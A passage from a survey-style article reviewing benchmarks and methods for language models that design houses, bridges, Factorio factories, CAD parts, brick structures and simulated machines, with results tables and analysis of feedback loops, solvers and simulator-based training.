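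- In the **single-script** procedure, the model writes code for the whole house, and the program tests the result.
- In the **self-managed** procedure, the model also writes one script, but the program tests the house after each phase, such as the foundation or the walls. If a phase fails, the model rewrites the whole script.
- In the **managed** procedure, the model writes one phase at a time. It can't continue until that phase passes two basic tests, and a failure leaves the earlier phases intact.

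The table shows the share of 1,200 houses that passed every structural test when the model could see the bare frame. The figures in brackets show the share that also matched the pictures. All these rates include retries, since the model sees the error messages and can try again under all three procedures, with five retries in the single-script version.

| Model | Single script | Self-managed | Managed |
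|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% (3.5%) | 30.2% (0.3%) | 33.3% (0.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% (7.1%) | 42.8% (0.3%) | 71.3% (3.1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% (3.1%) | 50.7% (1.9%) | 78.5% (4.3%) |

The best structural rate is 79.2%, but the best joint rate is 7.1%. Among Claude's single-script frames that passed every structural test, about one in ten looked like the requested house. Yang and colleagues report that models often built a generic, safe frame and ignored the pictures. Consistent with this, when the models saw only the finished exterior and not the frame, Claude's structural rate rose from 71.6% to 77.9% and Gemini's from 45.4% to 53.9%, though GPT-5's fell to 63.7%.

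The strict picture test accounts for some of the gap. For each view, a program compares the generated frame with the target pixel by pixel, counting only pixels where at least one of them has timber. The score is 1 minus ten times the mean squared difference, and a house needs 0.6 to pass. Timbers are thin, so a stud slightly out of place may match no pixels. Yang and colleagues describe the 0.6 threshold in one place as an average over the five views and in another as a minimum for every view, which is harder to meet.

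A more forgiving measure also gave low scores. It combines the number of pieces of each type, the share of pieces within 30 cm of their correct position, and the IoU of the whole frame, with 1 as a perfect score. Frames that passed the structural tests averaged between 0.13 and 0.23. Frames that failed scored about the same, so resemblance to the target is almost no help in predicting whether a frame is sound.

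GPT-5 ranked first and Gemini last with a single script, but the ranking reversed with managed phases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the procedure matters at least as much as the model. Most errors with single scripts were joists that were too long or sagged too much, while most errors with managed phases were pieces with no path to the ground.

Part of the reversal may come from the software around the models. In the managed procedure, Gemini had the full record of its construction, while Claude had only its last five steps. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5: it lists five steps in the text and the full record in the settings table. A model without access to the foundation it wrote ten steps earlier may well fail to connect a wall to it, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from memory.

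### Correcting a house from pictures

Yang and colleagues then tested whether models could make a structurally sound frame look more like the target. They started from single-script frames that had passed the structural tests but failed the picture test. In each of up to ten rounds, the model saw its frame beside the target and revised its code, and the program then repeated the structural tests.

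| Model | Average picture score before | After the last revision | Frames that looked more like the target | Frames still sound at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.408 | 0.441 | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.392 | 0.405 | 61.4% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.433 | 0.443 | 56.1% | 73.8% |

Most frames improved a little, but between a fifth and a third were no longer sound after the last revision. Average scores stayed far below the 0.6 needed to pass. In one example, a barn's roof ridge ran in the wrong direction. Claude corrected it over several rounds, GPT-5 ended up with a mixture of both directions, and Gemini changed very little.

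Pictures helped more during construction. When the models saw a comparison with the target after every step of the managed procedure, Claude's joint rate rose from 3.1% to 9.4%, the highest in the paper, and Gemini's rose from 4.3% to 8.9%, while GPT-5's stayed below 1%. Pictures may help more at this stage because a wrong footprint is easy to correct when only the foundation exists, but hard once hundreds of studs and rafters depend on it.

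### What the game and the building code leave out

Besiege tests whether a machine works, including failures that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only under the game's own physics. A water cannon never runs out of water, and its push stays the same at any speed. Powered wheels brake automatically when they stop. Some models put wheels on their bridges to hold them in place, and DeepSeek-3.1 gave this as its reason. This is a clever use of the game's rules but would be poor engineering advice for a real bridge. The close match between the library and Besiege shows only that the model and the game agree on where the parts are. BuildArena describes the benchmark as a controlled testbed, not a stand-in for manufacturing.

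DreamHouse is closer to real construction in that its limits for spans and sag come from standards that builders use. A frame that fails the span test has a fault a building inspector would recognise. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a frame is sound. Yang and colleagues call it "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a frame detailed enough to coordinate construction, and the tests leave out nails, screws and the bolts that hold a house to its foundation. None of the ten tests applies a sideways load, such as wind, and the load-path test would accept a wall that leans on a single point of contact.

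The two kinds of test therefore miss different errors. The arch with the short beam would fall in a simulator, but the load-path test would accept it. Besiege, however, has no rule against a floor that sags 13 mm, which could hold its load for years and still violate the building code. Using both tests would catch more errors than using either alone, but neither benchmark does so.

### Results from newer models

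DreamHouse's main results come from models released in 2025, and BuildArena's from models released in 2025 or earlier. BuildArena has since added three open models. The best, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, built working bridges in 35.9% of attempts on the shortest gap, 10.9% on the middle one and 0% on the longest. GPT-4o did slightly better on the shortest gap but never succeeded on the middle one. BuildArena's conference slides announce a version 2.0 and a construction challenge but contain no results.

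Open models did worse on houses. None of the houses that Kimi K2.5 and two smaller Qwen models attempted passed the structural tests, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 produced a frame the program could render for only 247 of 1,200 houses.

LMBuild best shows how late-2026 models perform. A model receives the name and a picture of an object, such as a wheelchair, then chooses or creates parts, places them and defines the joints between them. Each measure runs from 0 to 100.

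| Model | No collisions | Stability | Correct joints and movement | Works in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 86.7 | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.6 | 85.0 | 38.0 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 84.0 | 42.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.4 | 87.5 | 42.5 | 20.8 |

The leading models now nearly always build structures whose parts don't collide. These structures usually stand, but their moving parts usually don't work as they should. Liu and colleagues write that the best scores for working in simulation reach the mid-30s, but the highest in their results table is 22.1.

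Some of this gap comes from what the request leaves out. When Liu and colleagues also listed what the object had to do, scores for working in simulation rose by an average of 12.0 points. A model asked for a wheelchair evidently does not always work out that the front wheels need to swivel, but it can often build them that way once told. Three rounds of revision with error reports improved the overall results by only about 2%, perhaps because the models could already inspect their work while building.

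Current models can also design whole machines that move under their own control. In *ArtifactArena*, Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to design fighting robots, including the body, motors and control program. The robots fight on a raised circular platform in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. A robot loses if it touches the floor below, stops moving for too long or exceeds the size limit. To qualify, a robot must avoid losing to a 342 kg plastic block.

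Tiwary and colleagues also block some ways to exploit the simulator. They remove any settings that would cancel gravity or change how collisions work, and they make stronger motors heavier. They present the results as a measure of design and control in simulation, without claiming that the robots would work if built.

GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 1539, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 1310 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1223. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 229 points means GPT-6 Astra's robot should beat Claude Fable 5.1's in about 79% of matches. The top three stayed in the same order when Tiwary and colleagues replayed the tournament from new starting positions.

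Each model could use its ten calls to submit ten separate designs without feedback, improve one design using reports from the simulator, or work freely in a workspace with the simulator's code. Improving one design with simulator reports produced the strongest robot for 15 of the 21 models, including the top three. For four others, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, submitting ten separate designs worked better.

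## Building in steps with feedback from the environment

In ArtifactArena, a model revises its fighting robot after a report from the simulator. This is an example of a feedback loop. The model writes a program, the environment runs it, and the surrounding software returns a record of the result, such as an error message or a picture. The model then revises the program or writes the next part, until a test passes or the allowed rounds run out. The model's weights don't change during the loop, so it can use a record only while that record is in its prompt.

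*Inner Monologue* (2022), from Google, was an early version of this approach for robots. SayCan added each chosen skill to the written plan as if the robot had carried it out. Inner Monologue added a line after each skill recording whether it had worked, and could also add a list of the objects in view or a person's answer to a question. If the gripper missed a can, the failure appeared in the language model's prompt, so the model could try again.

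### What the model can learn from each signal

The arch with the short beam shows how much the choice of signal matters. Its program ran to the end, but the beam covered x = 0 to x = 3 when it should have reached x = 4.

| Signal | What the model would receive for the faulty arch | Checks it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | Nothing, because the program ran | Syntactic validity, executability |
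| Refused action | Nothing, unless the environment tests support as each part goes in | Executability, and any physical rules that the environment enforces |
| Measured geometry | The beam ends at x = 3.5, where the second pillar begins | Physical validity, and spatial correctness if the request gives positions or sizes |
| Rendered image | A beam that seems to meet the corner of the second pillar | Spatial correctness of the overall shape, and obvious physical faults such as floating parts |
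| Simulated behaviour | The beam tips and falls | Physical validity, functional success |

The signals also differ in how much they reveal about the cause of a failure. An error message usually gives a line number, and a refusal often comes with a reason. A fallen beam shows only that something was wrong, and the model has to work out whether the beam was too short or the pillar was in the wrong place. A measurement is precise, but it helps only if the model knows what the value should be. If the beam should be five cells long and the model chose four because the pillars stand four units apart, a report that the beam is four cells long will seem to confirm the mistake.

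### Factories built from Python programs

*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) connects language models to the video game Factorio. It gives a model most of these signals, but only when the model requests them. In Factorio, the player mines raw materials and builds machines that turn them into increasingly complicated goods, up to a rocket. Drills dig ore, furnaces smelt it into plates, and assemblers make products from the plates. Belts carry items between machines, and mechanical arms called inserters load and unload the machines. One misplaced inserter can cut off the supply to every machine further down the line.

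The model plays by writing Python programs with 10 functions that look things up and 13 that act. After each program, it receives the program's printed output and any error message. A program can place a drill on the nearest iron ore, print where the drill drops its ore, and use an assertion to stop with an error if the drill isn't working. If a program prints nothing, the model learns little about the factory. Variables carry over from one program to the next, but a saved record of a chest's contents doesn't update as the game runs.

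In each of the 24 fixed tasks, the model must build a factory that makes one product at a set rate, 16 a minute for solid items. The easiest task needs at most two machines and the hardest close to 100. The model starts with all the parts it needs and gets 128 steps. After each step, the game runs for 60 seconds without the model's help, and the task counts as solved if the factory reaches the rate after any step. This directly tests whether the factory works. In a separate open game, the model has 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it can.

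Hopkins and colleagues tested six models, with four attempts at each fixed task. The last column comes from their separate analysis of the programs the models wrote.

| Model | Attempts at fixed tasks that succeeded | Programs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 23.7% |
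| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% | 31.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 21 of 96 attempts (21.9%). It completed seven of the 24 tasks, so it probably succeeded in about three quarters of its attempts at those seven and in none at the other 17. Even the best models had difficulty coordinating more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients. They often put machines on top of one another or too close together to leave room for connections, and they put inserters in the wrong places.

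Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the highest error rate, about five times GPT-4o's. Print statements made up 43% of its lines, compared with 10% of GPT-4o's, so it seems to have tried things and looked at the results. GPT-4o wrote more assertions and made fewer mistakes that the game rejected. In successful attempts at the fixed tasks, 56% of steps ended in a program error from which the model recovered. A low error rate is therefore a poor indicator of building ability in this environment.

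Hopkins and colleagues report that the models were reasonably good at correcting a misused function but much worse at fixing a factory that made too little even though every program ran. The models often checked whether each machine was working but not whether the layout worked as a whole. An assembler can have power and the right recipe but still make nothing because the belt that should bring its plates stops one cell short.

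In the open game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest median production score, 293,206, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 54,998. Claude was the only model that consistently invested in research, which unlocked electric drills. It began using them around step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Hopkins and colleagues say they outperformed the models when they played with the same functions for the same amount of game time, but they don't give a human score.

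### Newer models in Factorio

The conference version by Hopkins and colleagues has 33 fixed tasks, but the next published tests returned to the original method. The project's website, *Factorio Learning Environment*, reports how the strongest models of September 2025 performed on version 0.3.0. For the first time, models solved some tasks in the harder half. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

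The average error rates were 23% for Claude Opus 4.1, 25% for GPT-5, 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% for Grok 4. None of Claude's errors were invalid Python, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Of Claude's errors, 97.7% came from actions that didn't fit the actual state of the game, meaning what was where.

The website's example of an iron gear wheel factory shows how the loop can work. The model correctly calculated that 16 gears a minute require 32 iron plates, and therefore two drills that each dig 30 ore a minute. It built the mine, furnaces and assembler, with chests to collect the plates. It then called a function that finds a route between two machines and lays a belt along it, but the call failed because the chests were in the way. The model removed two of them and tried again, but a third chest, at the assembler, blocked the other end. After it removed that one, the belt connected and the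 factory reached its target. The error messages helped the model find the mistake in its layout.

Other factories passed without a proper layout. On the more complex tasks, many successful models carried materials by hand and stored them in chests. The 60-second test makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A chest of 32 iron plates is enough for 16 gears, so an assembler could run for the whole minute without a further supply of iron. Higher targets would make this impractical, according to the website.

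Models have improved greatly since then, though the newer reports don't use the fixed tasks. *Prime Agent* (2026) presents software that lets a model assign subtasks to other agents. It describes a seven-day run in which Claude Sonnet 5 completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies and was still progressing at the end.

*GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with the game's enemies turned off. The model played through a small Python library that limited it to a human player's reach and view of the map. In Madden's earlier attempts, GPT-5.5 had failed to use belts at all. GPT-5.6 Sol used them, but late in the game it failed to connect some parts of the factory and repeatedly carried supplies between them to launch the rocket. This was a single run, so it does not show how often the model can finish the game. Spatial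 mistakes were also common in much smaller tasks. *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), a hobbyist's blog post from April, describes spending about an hour getting Claude Code to place a standard pair of coal drills.

### Measuring a part before accepting it

Factorio has no drawing of the correct factory, but a request for an engineering part usually gives its dimensions, so a program can measure the result. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) does this for parts made with CadQuery programs.

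A planning agent turns the request into a list of dimensions and features, and a coding agent writes the program using excerpts from the CadQuery documentation. If the program crashes, the system sends the error back for up to three corrections. If the program runs, the geometry software measures the part's volume, outer dimensions, centre of mass, and number of faces, edges and corners. A judge then compares the request with the code, the measurements and a rendered image from three angles. If the judge rejects the part, another agent revises the program, up to five times. Claude Sonnet writes the code and the stronger Claude Opus judges the result, so that no model evaluates its own work.

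Barkley and colleagues tested three versions on 100 parts (for Chamfer distance, lower is better).

| Version | Programs that ran | Median IoU | Median Chamfer distance | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, one attempt | 95% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 28.37 |
| Full system without images | 99% | 0.956 | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.963 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The rise in median IoU probably came from the plan and the documentation rather than the measurements. The judge accepted 88 of the 100 parts without a revision, so the geometric loop changed nothing for a typical part. The other 12 parts needed 13 revisions in total.

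The loop mattered more for the few parts that went badly wrong, which dominate the mean. Removing the images raised the mean distance on the 25 most complex parts from 1.42 to 49.68. Barkley and colleagues write that the simpler parts did about as well without images, but at least one of them must also have gone badly wrong, because the complex parts account for only about two thirds of the overall mean of 18.19.

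Measurements can miss a wrong shape. Suppose a request calls for a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with a 10 mm hole 20 mm to the left of its centre. If the program puts the hole 20 mm to the right, the volume, outer dimensions and number of faces are all still correct. The only measurement that changes is the centre of mass, which moves by about half a millimetre, and few requests specify that. A picture from above shows the hole on the wrong side.

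These tests show that images helped, but not how much the measurements contributed. Barkley and colleagues didn't test a version with images and no measurements, or one with the plan and documentation but no geometric loop. The scores also don't measure position or orientation, because the scoring program moves and rotates each part to line up with the reference before comparing them.

One accepted part, a quadcopter frame, had the same kind of fault as the arch. Its IoU was 0.985, but there were small gaps between the arms and the central hub. The judge accepted it on the first attempt because the gaps were hard to see from the three camera angles. If the gaps run all the way across, the frame consists of several separate bodies, and a program could have found the fault by counting them.

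### Simulations that run with the wrong physics

In CADSmith, the judge inspects every part whose code runs. In *PhysCodeBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that reacts only to crashes. Their benchmark asks for programs that simulate a described scene, such as a ball bouncing on a trampoline, in the physics engine Genesis. A program earns up to 50 points for running and producing a correct video file, and up to 50 for how well the video matches the description and how smoothly things move.

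Experts also wrote 436 physical assertions for the 200 test scenes, and an automatic checker tests them against the simulator's world state. For example, the ball's first rebound must reach between 60% and 95% of its drop height. The scene's program controls this through the restitution, the ratio of the ball's speed after a bounce to its speed before. The rebound height is the drop height times the square of that ratio. With a restitution of 0.85, a ball dropped from 1 metre rebounds to 0.85² = 0.72 metres and passes. With 1.4, it rebounds to 1.96 metres and goes higher with every bounce. Both programs run, and either could produce a smooth video.

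Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the commercial models, scoring 35.9 points and passing 23.8% of the assertions. Failed programs lower these results, so Xie and colleagues also looked at only the programs that ran. Among these, Claude's simulations passed 35.3% of the checks on physical laws, such as the conservation of momentum and energy.

Xie and colleagues then gave models three rounds in which to correct their own programs.

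| Model | First attempt | With three rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 38.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.9 | 39.8 |
| A 32-billion-parameter open model, trained on the benchmark's examples | 37.5 | 41.0 |

Self-correction raised scores by about four points. Claude gained slightly more, reaching 40.4, when it wrote five separate programs and a scorer picked the video that best matched the description. This comparison slightly favours the five programs, because a quarter of the total comes from the same kind of score used to pick the video. It still suggests that extra attempts could have produced most of the gain from self-correction. BuildArena's test of repaired bridges lacked this comparison.

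Xie and colleagues' own system, SMRF, scored 67.2 and passed 70.6% of the assertions. It uses three copies of the open model, one to write the program, one to fix crashes and one to refine the physical settings. With untrained copies, the system scored 33.7, so most of its lead came from training each copy for its role rather than from the loop. Without the copy that fixes crashes, the trained system scored 55.9 and passed 52.8% of the assertions.

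The correcting copy had learned from examples that included physical mistakes, such as the restitution of 1.4. However, it is used only when a program crashes, so it never receives a program that runs to the end but makes a ball gain height with every bounce. The assertions can detect such a program, but Xie and colleagues use them only for scoring and leave repair based on them to future work.

### Two critics for the same parts

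De Curtò and colleagues used LLMForge, their system for describing mechanical parts in JSON, to compare two kinds of feedback on the same task. Seven models each designed 97 parts, such as plates, boxes and brackets, with up to three rounds of revision. In one version, a program returned numerical scores for features such as whether the holes were visible and far enough from the edge. In the other, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B also looked at renders and described what was missing or wrong.

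With numerical feedback, the four strongest models produced their best version in the first revision for 62% to 83% of parts, depending on the model, and their average scores then declined. With the vision-language critic, their scores dipped slightly in the first revision and then improved. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B produced their best version in the second revision for just over half of the parts and in the third for about another third. The median improvement with the critic was about 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.025 with numerical feedback alone.

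De Curtò and colleagues conclude that numerical feedback fixes distinct faults in one pass, while descriptive feedback supports improvement over more passes. This comparison is weakened because the critic's own rating makes up 20% of the score in the version that uses the critic. A model can therefore raise its score by getting a higher rating, even if its design is no better. This seems to have happened with INTELLECT, a weak model. Its rating from the critic rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds, which alone adds 0.044 to the overall score, although only 29% of its parts became usable 3D shapes.

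The numerical feedback also had problems. The study's "silhouette IoU" measures how much of its bounding rectangle a part fills when seen from above, without comparing the part to a target shape. An upright cylinder fills only π/4, or 79%, of its rectangle, so even a perfect one loses points. This may partly explain the lower scores for cylinders, which de Curtò and colleagues attribute to other causes. The revision prompt also told models to round the edges if the part had no rounding. Following that instruction would add an unrequested feature to a plain plate, which may have contributed to the decline after the first revision.

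Both versions also gave the models help that a real user couldn't, because some of the feedback on missing features came from comparing the design with the correct answer.

### Repetition and broken factories

Feedback is most useful when it identifies one fault that the model can fix without disturbing the rest of the program or structure. SMRF's correcting copy fixed 88% of the errors in how a program used the physics engine, compared with 75% of those caused by using the wrong time step. BuildArena's feedback similarly helped more with bridges than with rockets.

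More feedback may not help when the model misunderstands the fault. In one Factorio run, GPT-4o misused the same function for 78 steps in a row and received the same error message each time. The prompt contained the last 32 steps in full and a short summary of older ones. After 32 repeats, every program shown in full contained the same mistake, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to repeat it, although Hopkins and colleagues didn't test this. GPT-4o mini gave up twice and repeatedly asked for a reset. Among the models of September 2025, Grok 4 often got stuck in this way, while GPT-5 usually recovered.

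CADSmith has a safeguard against repetition. The agent that revises the program sees every earlier attempt and the feedback on it, and from the third revision on it receives an instruction to reconsider the whole approach. No part in the test of the full system needed more than two revisions, so that test didn't show whether the instruction works.

A revision can also damage something that already worked. On the harder Factorio tasks, production often rose quickly and then fell because the models had misjudged the cause of a problem and broken working parts of the factory. A task counts as solved if the factory reaches its target after any step, so the success rates don't reflect damage done later. In DreamHouse, some sound frames failed the structural tests after models revised them to match a picture. A reset of the game world during the Sonnet 5 run in *Prime Agent* cut the model's technologies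 from five to one, and the model had to rebuild from there.

The risk depends on whether the loop has a reliable test for when to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that each revision repairs a faulty structure half the time but breaks a sound one a fifth of the time. If a test detects success and ends the loop, the chance of a sound structure after five revisions is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%. If nothing detects success and the model keeps revising, the chance levels off at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%, so extra rounds without a good test can be worthless. The test also has to cover every requirement, or the loop could stop on a faulty design, such as a quadcopter with loose arms.

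LLMForge avoids some of this damage by keeping the best-scoring version from all rounds. Keeping an old version is easy with a JSON file but harder with a factory, because each step changes a world that keeps running. A program could save the game before each change and reload the save if production falls. The Factorio project added agents that can backtrack in version 0.2.0, but the September 2025 tests left them out, so those results don't show how many broken factories could have been fixed by reloading a save.

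## Moving the geometry out of the text: solvers, checks and training

Reloading a saved game removes a misplaced machine only after the model has placed it. Researchers have also tried to prevent such errors by leaving less geometry for the model to get wrong. A solver can compute positions from spatial relations in the model's output, a program can check each part as the model writes it, or developers can train the model on the results of running its programs in a simulator.

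### Turning relations into equations

In SayCan, the language model chose a skill and other software worked out the movement. *Holodeck* (2023), which generates furnished rooms for training simulated robots, divides the work similarly. The language model states relations between objects, such as "coffee table, in front of, sofa", and a program turns each relation into a mathematical condition. For example, two objects are centre-aligned if they share an x or y coordinate. The program then places the objects one at a time, looking for positions that meet the conditions. When the language model wrote the furniture's coordinates itself, objects often overlapped or ended up outside the room.

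Suppose someone asks for a table 120 cm long, 60 cm deep and 75 cm high, with a top 3 cm thick and square legs 5 cm wide, "at the corners, flush with the edge". The origin is the point on the floor below the centre of the top. "Flush" means that each leg's outer faces line up with the edges of the top, so the leg's centre is half a leg's width in from those edges.

| Unknown | Equation | Result |
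|---|---|---|
| Distance of each leg's centre from the middle, along the length | x + 5/2 = 120/2 | 57.5 cm |
| The same distance along the depth | y + 5/2 = 60/2 | 27.5 cm |
| Length of each leg | h + 3 = 75 | 72 cm |
| Height of each leg's centre | z = h/2 | 36 cm |

The four legs therefore go at (±57.5, ±27.5). A model that writes the numbers directly might use the corner coordinates, (±60, ±30), and each leg would stick out by 2.5 cm on two sides. The program would still run and the table would still stand. With the equations, changing the length to 140 cm moves the legs to ±67.5 cm along that axis without further work by the model.

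The solver can't correct a wrong or missing relation. If the model translates "flush" as the leg's centre being on the edge, the equations give exactly 60. If it leaves out "flush", the solver can put the legs anywhere near the corners.

Relations can also conflict, and Holodeck allows some violations when it can't satisfy every condition. Suppose a request calls for a 50 cm nightstand on each side of a 160 cm wide bed, but the wall is only 240 cm long. The furniture needs 260 cm, so the solver might move one nightstand to another wall. Nothing would overlap, but the room would no longer match the request.

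*R³L* (2026), a paper on room layouts, criticises Holodeck's solver for considering only positions on a grid, which makes collisions easy to check but often produces valid layouts that don't fit the stated relations. With 10 cm spacing, for instance, the table's legs could go at 50 or 60 cm but not at 57.5 cm. LayoutVLM, a later system than Holodeck, starts from estimated positions and adjusts them to fit the relations. According to *R³L*, its results still depend on the starting positions and on whether the model stated the right relations.

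### Computing dimensions before writing the CAD program

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CADForge*, apply a similar idea to engineering software. Their system, published in October, receives one picture of an object and writes a CadQuery program that recreates it. For a picture of the table, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A vision-language model lists the parts in building order, with the top before the legs. It treats the four legs as one unit because they are identical.
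2. For each part, the model describes the shape and its relation to earlier parts, for example that the legs are square and flush with the corners of the top.
3. A language model writes a short Python program that looks up the stored dimensions of the top and calculates the size and position of the legs.
4. Another call to the model writes the CadQuery code, using these numbers.
5. A reviewer compares two renders with the picture. If something is wrong, it sends the part back either to the geometry steps or to the coding step.

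Lu and colleagues measured the results on 170 objects, including furniture and mechanical parts. The F-score in the table combines the share of points on the built surface that lie within 0.01 of the true surface with the share of points on the true surface that lie within 0.01 of the built one.

| Version | Chamfer distance, in thousandths (lower is better) | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 18.7 | 47.0% |
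| CADForge with GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 52.1% |
| CADForge without steps 2 and 3 | 18.3 | 47.6% |
| CADForge without the list of parts | 17.7 | 48.2% |
| CADForge without the reviewer | 19.4 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 17.4 | 49.2% |
| CADForge with GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4 | 56.2% |

Without the geometry steps, CADForge was barely better than GPT-5.5 alone, so the steps seem necessary for the gain. That test removed the written description as well as the calculation, so the calculation may account for only part of the difference. The geometry steps were not sufficient, because CADForge without the reviewer did worse than GPT-5.5 alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that without the reviewer, mistakes build up from one part to the next.

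CADForge stores only the key dimensions of each finished part. In a test on furniture, the model processed about 27,200 tokens per part with this method, compared with about 45,700 when it received the full history of the related parts, and the shapes were about as accurate.

The "solver" here is a program that the language model writes, so a wrong equation produces a wrong number with no warning. The picture also gives proportions but no scale. Still, the method suits objects that people describe by how their parts fit together. It would help much less with a "medieval castle", because its style doesn't translate into equations.

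### Checking each brick

BrickGPT, from *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, still writes its own coordinates, but a program checks them during generation. Its developers trained a language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on more than 47,000 stable structures. Each line of its output describes one brick. For example, `2x4 (3,5,0)` is a brick covering two cells along x and four along y, starting from the cell at x = 3, y = 5 on the ground.

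The system builds a structure as follows:

1. The model receives the request and all the bricks so far, and writes the next brick.
2. A program checks that the brick is one of the eight available types, lies inside the 20 × 20 × 20 grid and overlaps no earlier brick. If it fails, the program discards it and the model tries again, up to a set number of times.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the model signals that the structure is complete.
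4. The solver calculates the forces on every brick and gives each brick a stability score.
5. If any brick scores 0, the program finds the earliest such brick and removes it and everything after it. It then tests what is left, because the removed bricks may have been holding an earlier one in place, and repeats this until the remainder is stable.
6. The model continues from there. After 100 of these rollbacks, the program accepts the structure as it is.

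In step 2, a new brick `2x2 (4,8,0)` would fail after `2x4 (3,5,0)` because both cover the cell at x = 4, y = 8. In step 4, a brick's score depends on how hard the structure pulls on its connections. A connection can hold up to 0.98 newtons, so a brick whose most heavily loaded connection carries 0.49 newtons scores (0.98 − 0.49) / 0.98 = 0.5. A brick scores 0 if its connections would have to hold more than they can, or if the solver can't find forces that keep it at rest.

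The developers tested each version of the system on the same 250 requests.

| Version | Structures with only valid bricks | Stable structures |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| Check on each brick | 100% | 24.0% |
| Check on each brick, and rollback | 100% | 98.8% |

Checking each brick removed all the overlaps but left three quarters of the structures unstable. Rollback fixed nearly all of these. The typical structure needed only two rollbacks and took about 41 seconds.

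The checks did not appear to improve resemblance. Similarity between pictures of the built and target structures, measured with the image model DINOv2, averaged 0.888 with no checks and 0.880 with both. These averages include only valid structures, so they don't cover the same designs. The result fits BrickGPT's later LMBuild results, where it avoided every collision but scored poorly for resemblance.

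Rollback can work against the request. Suppose the model omits an arch's second pillar, which makes the beam unstable. The program removes the beam, although the mistake is the missing pillar. The model was trained on structures written from bottom to top, so it is unlikely to go back and add the pillar. It may well finish with something that stands but isn't an arch.

BrickGPT works because toy bricks have a small, complete set of rules and the solver can identify which brick fails. The stability test takes about a third of a second for most structures. When a Factorio factory makes too few gears, the shortfall doesn't show which machine to remove, and a program may have to run the game for a minute to detect it.

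### Machines written as connections

Solvers and checks do not change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a simulator scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring programs more likely.

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with BesiegeField, which uses the same game as BuildArena. The game's files list the position and rotation of every part, and the game computes which parts touch. In BesiegeField's format, the model instead names the existing part and the face that each new part attaches to, and a program calculates the position.

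Zhang and colleagues compared the two formats by having five models each try eight times per format to build a catapult. The models produced 26 valid machines in 40 attempts when they named connections, and 9 in 40 when they wrote coordinates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that connections suit language models much better. But the comparison mainly shows that the models had trouble with the coordinate file format, and it is weak evidence about whether they had trouble with the geometry. Only 10 of the 40 coordinate files were readable, and 9 of those were valid. With connections, 33 files were readable and 26 of those were valid.

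Naming connections also has a drawback, because the model no longer writes down where anything is. Zhang and colleagues gave models connection code for faulty machines and asked which parts overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.6% of the overlapping pairs, and none of the other seven models found more than 20.8%. Qwen3-Coder built five valid catapults when it also received a summary of which way the parts faced and which faces were free, and none without it.

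The next table shows the average and best scores after several rounds of revision with simulator feedback, counting only valid machines. The driving score is how far the machine travels, and the throwing score is how far it throws a boulder.

| Builder | Driving: average | Best | Throwing: average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 41.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.6 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
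| o3 | 28.4 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Codex 5.5, a coding agent that could look at pictures | 48.0 | 48.6 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Random changes, keeping the best | 10.4 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Codex 5.5, the newest system in the table, built the best cars, but its catapults threw the boulder less than half as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A car mostly needs its wheels to face the right way, while a catapult needs several parts to move together and release the boulder at the right moment. Each average covers at most eight machines, so small differences mean little.

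Zhang and colleagues first trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 9,982 machines that Gemini 2.5 Pro had designed, and then used reinforcement learning in the simulator. An invalid machine received a reward of 0, and a valid car's reward was the distance it drove. A catapult's reward was the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its distance, but only if the boulder rose above 3 metres, so a machine that rolled the boulder along the ground received no reward.

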